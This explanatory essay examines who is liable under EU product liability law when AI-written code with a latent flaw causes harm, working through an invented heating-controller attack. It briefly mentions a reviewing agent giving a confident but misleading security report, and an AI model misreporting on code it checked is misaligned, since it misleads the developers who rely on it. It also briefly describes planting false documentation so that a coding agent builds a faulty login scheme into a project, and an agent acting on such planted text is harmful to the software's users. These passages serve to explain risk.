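# Who is responsible when AI-written software causes harm long after it was written

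## How a hidden flaw in AI-written code comes to harm someone else

AI-written code is source code that an AI model produces, whether or not a person edits it. Programmers put it into libraries, apps and household devices, which other people sell and use. Some of it has latent flaws, which are defects present at release that go unnoticed until the software fails or someone attacks it. Researchers at Georgia Tech linked at least 35 software vulnerabilities disclosed in March 2026 to AI-generated code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

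The person harmed has usually never dealt with the company whose model wrote the code. Several other parties stand between them, and the law on which of them should pay is still changing. The European Commission has withdrawn its proposal for an AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed a member of the European Parliament about the gaps this left. A week later, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that EU lawmakers were split over whether to reintroduce such rules.

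### From the prompt to the injured person

The chain starts when someone asks in plain language for something like a login page, and a model turns the request into code. The AI provider, meaning the company that supplies the model or the coding tool, decides how to train the model, which strongly influences the kind of code it writes. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, explain why that code can be insecure even when nobody has tampered with anything. Training favours code that runs and does what the request literally asks for, and people seldom include their security needs in the request. With closed models, only the provider can correct this tendency at its source, because the methods for steering a model towards safer code need access to its internals. Once a customer has put the code into a project, the provider mostly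 cannot see where it ends up, which might be a recipe app or the software that controls a boiler.

The coding tool sits between the model and the person. It combines the request, the relevant project files and any standing instructions into the text that the model reads. It then runs the code the model writes and returns any error messages to the model for another attempt. How much of this process a person sees varies greatly. Jha and colleagues describe six levels of autonomy, from 0 to 5. At level 0, plain autocomplete, the developer approves each suggestion before it enters the file. At level 2, the developer approves sets of changes across many files. At level 4, a coding agent (an AI system that plans and makes changes to software over many steps with little supervision) writes, tests and submits a change by itself, and the person looks only at the finished result. The same agent can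 work at level 2 in one office and level 4 in another, so nobody can tell from the tool's name how closely a person looked at the code.

The developer who accepts AI-written code has, in principle, more control over it than anyone, because they can read it, test it or reject it, but they may not check it carefully. In one experiment described by Jha and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet rated its security more highly. A separate study of people programming in C found a smaller effect. *When the Vibes Are Off* (Kemper, 2025) discusses "vibe coding", in which people build software entirely by prompting and accept the result without thorough review. Many of them have no programming experience and could not review the code themselves. Adding an AI reviewer may not solve the problem. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives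 the example of a developer who trusts a reviewing agent's confident but misleading security report and approves the change, which makes it hard to determine who is liable for the breach that follows.

The accepted code often goes into a component, a piece of software that others build into something larger, such as a library of login functions. The component's maintainers can correct a flaw and publish a new version, but they often do not know who has built on their work, and they cannot make anyone install the correction. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Code in the Wild* that once a developer has merged code into a project, most tools and processes treat it the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it.

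The next party is the product maker, the company that puts the finished product on the market under its own name. It chooses the components, tests the whole and can usually send out updates after the sale. If the library is open source, the product maker's engineers can read every line, but they cannot see the prompt, the model or how carefully anyone checked the output. Legal scholars call this limit the "accountability horizon". *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains that companies can see little of the supply chain beyond their contractual partners. When volunteers maintain the library, the product maker may not even have a contractual partner there, only a licence text.

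The people who supply code do not always know about a danger in it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) mentions commercial secrecy as one likely reason why knowledge of risks is not passed on, but adds that a supplier may not realise it has created a risk, or that the risk may arise only when several suppliers' technologies are combined. That analysis concerns AI services rather than AI-written code, but the last point applies well to both. A login check that is good enough for a hobby project can be dangerous in a heating system, and neither the library's author nor the model's provider has any say in whether the two are combined.

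The business or household that uses the product and the person who gets hurt come last in the chain. The injured person may be the user, or a tenant, guest or neighbour. Users can choose a password and install updates, but they can hardly judge the code. Kemper notes that customers cannot fully assess how secure a product is, and that consumers often care more about other features. The injured person sees only the effect of the flaw, such as a cold house or an empty bank account.

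### Why the harm comes late

Most latent flaws of this kind are omissions, which are easy to miss in testing because a test checks only what its author thought to check. Kemper makes the same point about automated security testing, which can only check code against predefined standards and may overlook complex or new vulnerabilities. If the same agent writes both the code and the tests, both may well have the same gap.

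In March 2025 the American internet company Cloudflare released a library for OAuth, a common system that lets people log in to one service through another. *Reviewing Cloudflare's AI coded Workers OAuth Provider*, a review on a personal website, describes the library as largely written with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. The library did not properly check that the address it sent users to after login was on the list of permitted addresses, which is a basic safeguard in OAuth. The flaw received a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, with a severity score of 6 out of 10. That entry, OpenCVE's *Missing validation of redirect_uri on authorize endpoint* (2025), says that the library's author "knew what he was doing but flubbed it", and that he had thought about this requirement while designing the library.

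The check was missing even though the person in charge was an expert who knew the rule. It is not obvious that the AI deserves the blame, since the author accepted it himself. The flaw came to light within about two months, but in a less prominent library it might have gone unnoticed for years.

Meanwhile people copy the code. Thousands of projects may download the same library, as with any software, and an AI model may also write the same flaw into unrelated projects. Wang and colleagues examined code from the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, along with more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. They found nearly identical insecure passages in unrelated projects, which they attribute to shared models rather than shared maintainers. Flaws from AI also lasted longer and spread to more files where review was shallow. Their detector correctly distinguished AI-written from human-written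 code only about 72% of the time, so these findings are tentative. But the shared-model explanation is plausible, because a model tends to give similar answers to similar requests.

The second kind of copying is harder to undo. When someone finds a flaw in a library, a CVE alerts everyone who uses that library, but there is no such alert for a flaw that a model has written into fifty separate projects. Jha and colleagues note this gap and propose an equivalent of the CVE process for AI-generated code, which would link reports to model versions and types of prompt.

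Finally, something has to trigger the flaw. Sometimes it is an unusual input, such as a date or a name in a format that nobody tried. Often it is an attacker, who chooses the moment and has more to gain once the code is in many homes. The attacker may even have planted the flaw. Jha and colleagues describe how false documentation, placed where a coding agent will retrieve it, can lead the agent to build a faulty login scheme into a whole project. Whoever later investigates may well mistake the result for an ordinary defect.

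### An invented case: the heating controllers

The following case is invented. In November 2027 an unpaid volunteer asks a coding agent to write the login check for a free open-source library that lets people operate household devices from a phone. The agent writes the check and some tests in which a phone with a valid login token (a string of characters that proves who is asking) gets in and a phone with a forged token does not. The tests pass, and the volunteer skims the change and accepts it. But the code never checks whether the token belongs to the device being opened, so a valid token for one device opens all the others.

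In January 2028 a company starts selling heating controllers in the EU that use this library. The company tests them with its own app, in which each phone contacts only its owner's controller, and finds nothing wrong.

In March 2029, during a frost, an attacker takes the token from a single controller and uses it to shut off the heating in a large number of buildings. The losses are as follows:

- In one household the pipes freeze and burst, causing €9,000 of damage.
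- A hotel chain cannot heat its rooms and loses €400,000 in bookings, though its buildings are unharmed.
- The product maker spends €1.2 million on an emergency repair of the controllers.

The attacker is the obvious person to sue, but nobody can find them. Sixteen months have passed since the agent wrote the check. The losses total about €1.6 million, and the only physical damage, the burst pipes, accounts for just over 0.5% of that.

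### The legal ideas

Negligence is liability for harm that a person causes by failing to take reasonable care. To win a negligence claim against the volunteer, the household would have to show that the volunteer owed it a duty of care, that a careful person would have tested a token on the wrong device, and that the test would have prevented the damage. A claim against the AI provider would probably be even harder to win, because the household would have to show what a careful company would have done differently when training the model.

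Under strict liability, the injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, and the producer pays however careful it was. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Product Liability Directive, applies this rule to defective products, including software. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it covers the controllers.

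The type of loss matters as much as the type of fault. Pure economic loss is lost money that does not result from injury or property damage. The household's €9,000 is property damage. The hotel chain's €400,000 is pure economic loss because none of the chain's property was damaged, and the cost of the emergency repair is also pure economic loss. Together, these two make up nearly all the money lost in this case. Courts in many countries are reluctant to award compensation for pure economic loss outside a contract, partly because one failure can cause an almost unlimited number of people to lose money.

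Often more than one party is liable for the same damage. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them, and the party that pays can then seek part of it from the others, which is called its right of recourse. If one liable company is bankrupt, the others bear its share instead of the victim. So if the product maker and an upstream supplier were both liable to the household, the household could collect €9,000 from the product maker alone, which could then try to recover part of it from the supplier.

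Finally, an injured person must go to court within a set time, called the limitation period. Under the directive, this is three years from the day the person knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. For the household, it ends in March 2032 at the earliest. There is also an outer limit, normally ten years after the product came onto the market, regardless of what anyone knew. For a controller sold in January 2028, that is January 2038. Because the ten years run from the product's release rather than from when the code was written, the same login check in a controller first sold in 2035 could still lead to a claim in 2044, seventeen years after the agent wrote it.

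### Who should pay, and can anyone trace the code?

The case raises the questions of who should pay for the losses and whether anyone can show that a particular AI model wrote the faulty check. Under strict liability, the household only has to show that its controller was defective, and it doesn't need to know that an AI was involved. The origin of the code becomes important when the product maker, after paying the household, tries to recover some of the money from someone further up the supply chain, or when the AI provider wants to stop its model from writing the same flaw again. Either would need a provenance record (data on who or what produced a piece of code, when and with which tool) or some other proof of origin.

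On who should pay, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. That sounds sensible, but in the heating case these point in different directions. The agent and the volunteer contributed the flaw, the product maker had control over the controllers once they were on the market, and nobody knew. The main views put the weight in different places:

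- The maker of the finished product should pay the people it injures, because it chose the components and earns money from the sale.
- The AI provider should share the cost, since one model can write the same flaw into many unrelated projects and only its provider can retrain it.
- Contracts and negligence law can settle the matter, much as the tools' terms of service already define accountability in practice, according to Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*.
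- Whoever else pays, people who give their code away should not, because they receive nothing for it and have no control over what others build with it.
- Safety rules should do most of the work by getting flaws fixed before they hurt anyone, as the EU is attempting with the Cyber Resilience Act, a regulation on the security of digital products whose reporting duties took effect in September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced.

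## The view that the maker of the finished product should pay

The family whose pipes burst in the heating case can identify only the company named on the controller. They have never heard of the volunteer who published the login check, do not know that a coding agent wrote it, and cannot find the attacker. On this view, knowing the company's name should be enough for them to claim compensation. A company that sells heating controllers across the EU usually has assets and insurance, so it can pay a €9,000 claim far more easily than a family or an unpaid volunteer can. It can also include the expected cost of such claims in its prices, which spreads the loss over everyone who buys a controller.

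The company also chose the library. It could have picked another one, paid someone to review it, or spent a few minutes testing whether one controller's token worked on another. Unlike the volunteer and the AI provider, it knew the login check would be used to keep strangers from controlling people's heating in winter.

The argument most relevant to AI-written code is that the victim does not have to prove who or what wrote the faulty lines. A rule that depended on AI authorship would require evidence that often does not exist, and would give companies a reason not to create it. Under strict liability, the maker has little to lose by recording who or what wrote the code, because it is liable either way.

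The European Parliament and Council put this view into law in the EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). They describe liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern production fairly. This description appears in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read the binding articles but are not binding themselves.

### Which products and which companies

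A lawyer for the household would start with Article 4, under which software is a product. Under Recital 13, this is true however the software is supplied, so a program on a device, a program in the cloud and a subscription service all qualify. Information is not a product, and the recital's examples of information include "the mere source code of software". That exclusion matters to whether a coding tool's output is itself a product, but it does not affect the household's claim, because the controller is a physical object with a working program inside.

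The faulty check might have run on the company's server instead of in the device. Article 4 addresses this with the term "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. The recitals give the example of a service that controls the temperature of a smart fridge, which is very similar to a heating controller. Ordinary internet access does not count.

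The definition of a manufacturer covers a company that develops a product, has someone else make it, or merely puts its name or trademark on it. If the heating company had bought finished controllers from a factory and added its logo, it would still be the manufacturer. Article 8 makes the manufacturer liable for the defective product, including any damage from a defective component that it built in or allowed someone else to build in. Recital 15 describes a case almost exactly like the heating one, in which a manufacturer puts volunteers' free software into a commercial product. The manufacturer can be liable for that software's defects, but the volunteers are not, because the directive exempts non-commercial open-source software.

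When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the household can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, or, if the EU has neither, from the fulfilment company that stores and ships the goods. If the household can identify none of these, it can ask the shop, which becomes liable unless it names a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within one month. An online marketplace can become liable in the same way if an average consumer would think it was supplying the product. Without these back-ups, the promise of "one party to sue" would be worth little for cheap devices from abroad.

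Some people who build software may not realize that they count as manufacturers under the new liability rules. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) writes as someone who works in communications in Austria, builds software tools with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and is about to let other people test a first app. Januschewsky argues that these rules matter more than the EU's AI Act for small businesses that build software, and that anyone who rebuilds an open-source project and supplies it to customers as their own product should expect to be treated as its manufacturer. Januschewsky also reasons that tools kept for one's own use stay outside the rules because nobody places them on the market. That may be too optimistic, because Article 4 also counts a person who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, and the directive covers products that a business puts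 into service without selling them. A landlord who has an agent write the heating software for a block of flats could well be a manufacturer.

### Which losses count

Article 5 gives the right to compensation to natural persons, meaning people rather than companies. Article 6 limits compensation to three kinds of damage: death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property; and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work.

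The burst pipes count as damaged property. Article 6 excludes the defective product itself, so the family cannot claim the price of the controller. It also excludes a larger product ruined by a faulty component inside it. If a boiler company had built the controller into its boiler and the frost had cracked the boiler, the family could not claim for the boiler either. But the pipes are part of the house, so neither exclusion applies to them.

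The family can claim the full €9,000 because, as Januschewsky notes, the old €500 deductible for property damage has gone. They can also claim other material losses that follow from the damage, such as a hotel bill while the plumber works. Compensation for distress depends on national law. If the family's home insurer has already paid for the repairs, it can bring the claim in their place under Article 5. Insurers may well bring many of these cases, because an insurer with several hundred burst-pipe claims can afford expert witnesses that a single family cannot.

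The hotel chain recovers none of its €400,000 loss. It is a company, and Article 5 protects only natural persons. Its loss is also purely economic, which recital 24 lists among the harms that do not trigger liability by themselves. Damage from burst pipes in the hotel would not have been covered either, since Article 6 excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes.

The boundary produces some odd results. Suppose a woman lets two rooms in the house where she lives. The house is mixed-use property, which the directive protects. If her pipes burst, the bookings she loses during the repairs seem to count as a material loss resulting from the damage. But if the rooms only get too cold to let, she has no claim for the same lost bookings.

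| Loss after the attack | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Household's burst pipes, €9,000 | Yes | Property of a natural person |
| Hotel chain's bookings, €400,000 | No | Company; pure economic loss |
| Maker's emergency repair, €1.2 million | No | The maker's own cost |
| Burst pipes in a hotel | No | Purely professional property |
| Lost bookings after pipes burst in the host's own home | Probably | Follows from damage to mixed-use property |
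| A stranger learns when a family is away | No | Privacy infringement, which other laws cover |

### Proving that the controller was defective

Under Article 10, the family still bears the burden of proof, and the defect is the hardest part to prove. A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect. They must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, how it will interact with other products, and the cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety. According to Recital 32, a security vulnerability alone can make a product defective.

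A controller that accepts a token from someone else's device very likely fails this test, and a warning in the manual would not change that. The company can still fix its product without conceding that it was defective, because releasing a better version does not by itself show a defect in the earlier one.

Article 9 helps the family, who cannot see the code. Once they have presented enough facts to make their claim plausible, the company must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. Showing that many controllers shut down on the same night would probably be enough. They could then request the source code of the login check, the test reports and the company's internal account of the attack. A court can order the company to present this evidence in a form that a layperson can follow, and under recital 42 the company must also disclose documents that it has to compile for the purpose. If the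 company does not comply, the court presumes that the controller was defective.

Article 9 does not cover everyone in the chain. The log of the volunteer's session with the coding agent is on someone else's computer, and recital 43 leaves evidence from third parties to national law. The family does not need that log, because they only have to show what the controller's software did.

Article 10 offers three other ways to a presumption of defect, each with a catch in this case:

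- The family can show that the controller breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of damage. The Cyber Resilience Act may supply one, although the company could argue that cybersecurity rules are not aimed at burst pipes.
- They can point to an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, for which the recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle. Heating that fails in a frost looks similar. The company would reply that the controller correctly carried out a command that came with a valid token.
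- They can argue that technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. They then need to show only that a defect is likely.

The third route is less helpful for AI-written code than it first appears. Recital 48 relieves claimants of having to explain the inner workings of an AI system, but the heating controller is not an AI system. Although a model wrote its login check, the result is ordinary code, and an expert who reads it can see that the check never compares the token with the device. A judge may therefore decide that, once the company has disclosed the code, proof is expensive but not excessively difficult.

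Once the family has established the defect, the court also presumes that it caused the damage, provided the damage is of a kind that typically goes with that defect. Under recital 30, a court may also find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. This suits software well because every controller with the same version contains the same mistake. Later claims should therefore be much easier once the first has succeeded.

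National laws may change these thresholds. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three product liability lawyers, report that Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on difficult proof in their draft laws. The directive does not expressly allow this, and they expect claimants to sue in the country with the easiest standard until a court settles whether it is allowed.

Industry groups dislike this part of the directive most. In *Referentenentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), the German chambers of commerce (DIHK) object that the disclosure rules contradict basic principles of German civil procedure and will force companies to keep costly records to protect themselves against speculative requests for evidence. The Federation of German Industries (BDI, 2026) warns of abusive lawsuits and asks courts to read the new rules narrowly.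 According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, a Brussels business group wants the European Commission to publish guidance on the presumptions.

The worry about cost is reasonable, particularly for a small firm that has never had to explain its software to a judge. Abuse is a less convincing worry, because courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, they can restrict access to trade secrets, and the company may rebut each presumption. Without disclosure, only the company would know what the login check did, and strict liability would do little to help the family.

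### The attacker, the small print and the update nobody installed

Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect also contributed to the damage, so the company cannot reduce what it owes by blaming the attacker. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The family can recover the whole €9,000 from the company, which can then look for the attacker. This may be the directive's most important rule for latent flaws in software, since so many of them do no harm until an attacker exploits them.

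If the company had sent out a correction in February 2029 and the family had carelessly ignored it for a month, a court could reduce or refuse their compensation, but there was no correction to install. The rule gives manufacturers a good reason to issue fixes quickly, and perhaps to install them automatically.

The company cannot rely on its terms of sale either. Under Article 15, neither a contract nor national law can limit or exclude its liability to the injured person, and recital 56 rules out financial caps. A sentence in the app's terms that excludes all liability for "third-party components" would have no effect on the family's claim. The BDI counts the end of liability limits among the changes that put industry at a disadvantage. Without limits, the largest possible loss is harder to predict, which matters to a company when the same mistake is in every unit it has sold.

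Article 11 lists the remaining defences. A manufacturer is not liable if it never placed the product on the market or if the defect exists because the product complied with a legal requirement, but neither defence applies here. A commercial component supplier also has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the finished product or in the product maker's instructions to the supplier. The supplier might use this defence if its login check was safe for the single-device use the product maker had specified and became dangerous only because the product maker connected thousands of devices. The other two defences concern time.

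### When the flaw surfaces years later

Traditional product liability depends on whether a product was defective when it left the factory. Article 11 keeps this idea by excusing a manufacturer that shows the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. The heating company cannot use this defence because the faulty check was already in the controller in January 2028. Under strict liability, it does not matter that nobody knew about it.

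Software changes after the sale, however, so Article 11(2) adjusts the rule. The manufacturer cannot use the defence that the defect arose later if the cause was software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, and was within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4, control includes the ability to supply updates. So if the company ships an update in 2031 that contains a new flaw written by a coding agent, it is liable for that flaw too. It is also liable if the original code was good enough for 2028 but attackers have since found a way to bypass its protections and the company has not supplied a fix.

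A company could try to avoid this liability by making devices that cannot receive updates. Its control would then end at the sale, which would give it a better defence against defects that arise afterwards. It would have no better defence against flaws that were present from the start, and no way to repair them. The directive does not require companies to provide updates, so any duty to do so has to come from safety rules.

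The last defence, which lawyers call the development risk defence, applies if the manufacturer proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to find the defect. Recital 52 defines this as the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so what the company itself knew does not matter. The defence would fail for the missing login check, because a tester with two controllers would have found the mistake in 2028.

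The same goes for most flaws in AI-written code, which tend to be familiar mistakes that nobody looked for. The defence might succeed where the software relied on an encryption method that every expert then considered secure. But the recital refers to the whole period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control. If researchers broke the method in 2031 and the company could still send updates, it would probably lose the defence for any later harm.

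Countries may depart from this defence within limits. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering.

The directive's two time limits then apply to the claim: three years from when the injured person knows, or should know, enough to sue (Article 16), and ten years from the product's release (Article 17). An injured person who has already gone to court is safe from the ten-year limit. Suppose that in the heating case the company publishes a security notice three months after the attack. The dates would then be as follows:

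- January 2028: the household's controller reaches the market, and the ten-year period begins.
- March 2029: the pipes burst. The family knows the damage and the name on the controller, but perhaps not yet that the controller was defective.
- June 2029: the company's notice describes the faulty login check. The three-year period begins now at the latest.
- June 2032: the three-year period ends. The company might argue that press reports in March 2029 should have alerted the family, so a cautious lawyer would sue by March 2032.
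- January 2038: the ten-year period ends.

For this family, the three-year limit is the one that matters, and it leaves them plenty of time. For a flaw that stays hidden longer, the ten-year limit matters more. If the attack came in December 2037, a family with burst pipes would have about a month to go to court. By February 2038 it would have no claim under the directive, even if the company was still selling controllers and sending updates to the old ones.

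Article 17 extends the ten-year limit to 25 years where a personal injury is slow to appear. In the heating case that would mean January 2053. The extension may help a person whose lungs deteriorate over fifteen years because of a defective ventilation system, but it does not help a person hurt on the spot in year eleven by a flaw that had been in the code since the first day. The lawmakers' stated reason for a cut-off is that products age and safety standards rise, so liability with no time limit would be unreasonable. That is a fair point about a worn-out machine, but it is less persuasive for a login check, which does not wear out and was as faulty on the day of sale as it is ten years later.

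Under recital 58, an ordinary update does not restart the ten years, but a substantial modification does, because it changes what the product does or how risky it is and so in effect makes it a new product. An update in 2033 that let the controller run a type of boiler it was never designed for might therefore extend liability to 2043. But if a coding agent writes a new flaw into a routine security update in the summer of 2037, the company is liable for that flaw for only about six months. The later a routine update introduces a flaw, the less time people have to seek compensation for it, which seems hard to justify for products that companies maintain for decades.

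### Where the law was in place by December 2026

Each EU country has to write a directive into national law before a family can rely on it against a company (LexBlog, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025). The deadline for this directive is 9 December 2026. Hungary adopted its law first, on 16 December 2025. Lithuania followed on 25 June 2026 and Croatia on 7 July, according to Reed Smith.

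Germany came next. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026), a notice on the parliament's website, gave 8 October 2026 as the date of the vote. Januschewsky reports that the Bundestag passed the law that day and that the official gazette published it on 27 October. At least four of the 27 member states had therefore adopted a law by early December. By Reed Smith's count, Slovakia and the Netherlands were close to adoption in about September, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public sign of progress.

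Austria, for example, was running late. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October, and consultation closed on 12 November. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Januschewsky found no government bill on the parliament's website. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally has to rely on the old national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. By January 2028, when the heating controllers go on sale, most of the late countries will probably have passed their new laws.

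The directive's original text covered products that reached the market after 9 December 2026. A correction of 7 May 2026 changed this to "after 8 December 2026". Lanphear and colleagues call the mistake a typo, but it would have left products launched on 9 December covered by neither the new directive nor the 1985 one, which still governs products that reached the market before that day.

Products from before that date stay under the old rules. Since the 1985 directive has a ten-year cut-off, both sets of rules will be in use until December 2036. A family with a controller from 2025 can still sue its manufacturer for a defect, because a controller is a physical object and counts as a product under either law. However, the family cannot rely on the new presumptions and disclosure rules. A family with only an app from 2025 is worse off, because lawyers disagreed over whether software counted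 as a product under the old law.

Even where the new law is in force, nobody yet knows how strict it will be in practice. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, notes that courts must still decide when a software fault gives rise to a claim. The burst pipes are an easy case, but it is harder to say whether a family could claim for a bug that deleted half of its photographs if it could have kept a back-up.

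### The losses that stay where they fall

The directive shifts €9,000 of the roughly €1.6 million lost in the heating case. If the attack had burst the pipes of a thousand homes, it would shift €9 million. The directive works well for its purpose of compensating people for injuries and for damage to their homes and belongings. But software failures often cause other kinds of loss, such as when they stop businesses from trading, expose private information or send money to the wrong place.

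This gap also affects consumers. If a flaw in a budgeting app lets a thief empty someone's bank account, the victim has suffered no injury and no damage to any object, so the loss is probably pure economic loss. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is likewise liable without fault for harm to people, but not for the money they lose. The directive does not impose liability for breaches of privacy either, although data protection law gives victims a separate claim.

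Defenders of the directive reasonably argue that businesses can protect themselves better than families can. A hotel chain can buy insurance against interruptions, negotiate with its suppliers, or keep electric heaters in the basement, while a family has fewer of these options. If every company whose business suffered from a software failure could claim without proving fault, a single flaw might also bankrupt a manufacturer before any injured person was paid. These arguments explain why lawmakers excluded business losses from no-fault claims, but contracts and negligence law must still determine who pays for most of the losses in the heating case.

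The assumption that the maker can pay is also weak. With AI, one person with no programming experience can build and sell an app in a weekend. That person is a manufacturer under Article 4, with the same unlimited liability as the heating company, and may have neither insurance nor savings. The directive does not require manufacturers to insure themselves, so an injured customer may win in court and collect nothing. The argument that the maker has chosen and tested the components also fits such a seller poorly, since someone who cannot read code has tested very little.

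### Who pays the maker back

The case for making one company pay first is stronger if that company can later recover part of the cost from whoever caused the defect. Articles 12 and 14 provide for this through joint and several liability and a right of recourse, but national law determines each company's share.

If the login library had come from a software firm with twelve employees that sold it for a fee, the heating company could normally claim some or all of the €9,000 from that firm after paying the family. The heating company can waive this right of recourse in the contract, and Article 12(2) makes the waiver binding if the supplier was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the component on the market. A subsidiary of a large technology group cannot use this rule, because partner and linked companies count towards its size.

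The lawmakers wanted to support innovation by small software firms, and recital 54 adds that the product maker is liable for the whole product anyway. Oddly, the waiver protects the small supplier from the heating company but not from the family, which can still sue the supplier directly for everything. Small suppliers therefore still have reason to fear the new regime. In January 2026 the Bundesrat, the upper house of the German parliament, drew attention to the financial burden on manufacturers, especially those that make components, in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

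In the original case, the heating company has no supplier to pursue. Article 14 allows recourse only against parties who are liable under Article 8, and the volunteer is not. Article 14 also does not cover the €1.2 million emergency repair, because it applies to a company that has compensated an injured person, and the heating company spent this money on its own controllers. The company therefore bears the entire loss from a mistake it did not make, although it could have found the mistake with a simple test.

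Many people will find that acceptable. A company that earns money from free software and does not test it has little reason to complain, and it may test with two controllers next time. The result is less satisfying when the same model has written the same flaw into the products of fifty different companies. Each of the fifty pays for its own customers' pipes and corrects its own code, but only the model's developer can retrain the model. The fifty could put financial pressure on that developer only if the coding tool, or the code it produced, counts as a defective product or component under Article 8.

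## The view that the AI provider should share the cost

Suppose each of the fifty companies with the same faulty login check loses €180,000. Together they lose €9 million, so correcting the model would be worthwhile even if it cost €2 million. But no single company would spend €2 million to avoid losing €180,000, even if it could retrain the model. The AI provider can retrain it, and the correction would also protect future projects that use the model to write a login check. The provider has some reason to act to protect its reputation, but it has less reason if the losses always fall on other people.

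If the product maker is an uninsured weekend app builder, sharing liability would also let an injured customer sue a second party with money to pay. Another argument is fairness to the app builder. According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), users could face disproportionate liability for security flaws in generated code that they were unaware of and could not reasonably have detected.

The product maker would remain liable even if the AI provider shared the cost. In the heating case, the family would still claim from the heating company. The company could recover part of the money from the provider only if the provider is also liable under Article 8 of the Product Liability Directive. A lawyer could argue either that the login check is a defective component of the controller or that the coding tool is itself a defective product.

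### The code as a defective component

Article 8 makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the component made the product defective and the product maker built it in or agreed to someone else doing so. The European Parliament and the Council defined a component as any item, "whether tangible or intangible", that is part of a product or connected with it, so a login check easily qualifies.

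It may not matter whether the login check would count as a product by itself. The directive does not cover services as such, but it treats related services as components. Recital 36 also allows a claim against the manufacturer of a component added outside the product maker's control, if the component "itself is a product". That condition would be pointless if every component had to be a product.

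The obstacle is recital 13, which excludes "mere source code" because it counts as information. A coding agent delivers source code, which does nothing until someone runs it. Recital 16 makes an exception for digital manufacturing files, such as the design file for a 3D-printed part, because they let machines make an object automatically. Source code is arguably similar, since a computer turns it into a working program automatically. But the lawmakers could have extended the exception to source code and did not.

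*Time to Pay Up, Vibe Coders* (Henneberg, 2026) reports a way around this obstacle from an article by Raphael Brenner. Brenner regards source code as information and only machine-executable code as software. But if a manufacturer uses a developer's source code in a product, the developer who supplied it can be liable for its bugs as the manufacturer of a defective component. This makes sense of the word "mere". A login check printed in a textbook is mere source code, while the same lines running in a heating controller control who can turn off the heating. If a freelance programmer can be liable on this basis, it is hard to see why a company that sells programming by a model should not be.

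The provider would probably cite the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). An Austrian newspaper column had advised people with rheumatism to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and the paper was merely its medium. The publisher, the printer and the author were therefore not strictly liable, although the Court left open claims on other grounds, such as fault.

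A provider could likewise say that it only offers advice on how to write a login check. That argument is fairly convincing when a chatbot explains the check to a programmer, but much less so when an agent writes the check directly into the project. The Court reasoned that the horseradish advice was not one of the newspaper's inherent characteristics. A login check, however, determines how the controller behaves. The law has also changed since then. The Court started from a definition of "product" that covered only movables, as *Newspaper advice that causes damage is not covered* recounts, but the new directive expressly includes software.

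In the heating case, though, the component argument probably fails because the heating company incorporated the volunteer's library and received nothing from the provider. The provider can argue that it never placed the login check on the market, which is a complete defence under Article 11, and that the check's manufacturer is the volunteer, whom the directive exempts. The family could reply that the volunteer merely had the code made, as a company might have a product made in someone else's factory, and that the factory is a manufacturer too. This argument is clever, but accepting it would be a bold step for a court.

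The argument is much stronger if the heating company's own engineers used the coding agent, because the code then goes directly from the provider's service into the product. The provider would look closely at the prompt, because it could use the defence for suppliers who followed the product maker's instructions. It would have that defence if an engineer asked for a login check for a single device, but not if the engineer simply asked for a secure login.

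### The coding tool as a defective product

The second argument avoids the problem of source code because a coding tool is itself software, and recital 13 counts providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The family can bring a claim even if it never used the tool. The difficulty is proving that the tool was defective, which depends on how much safety the public is entitled to expect from it.

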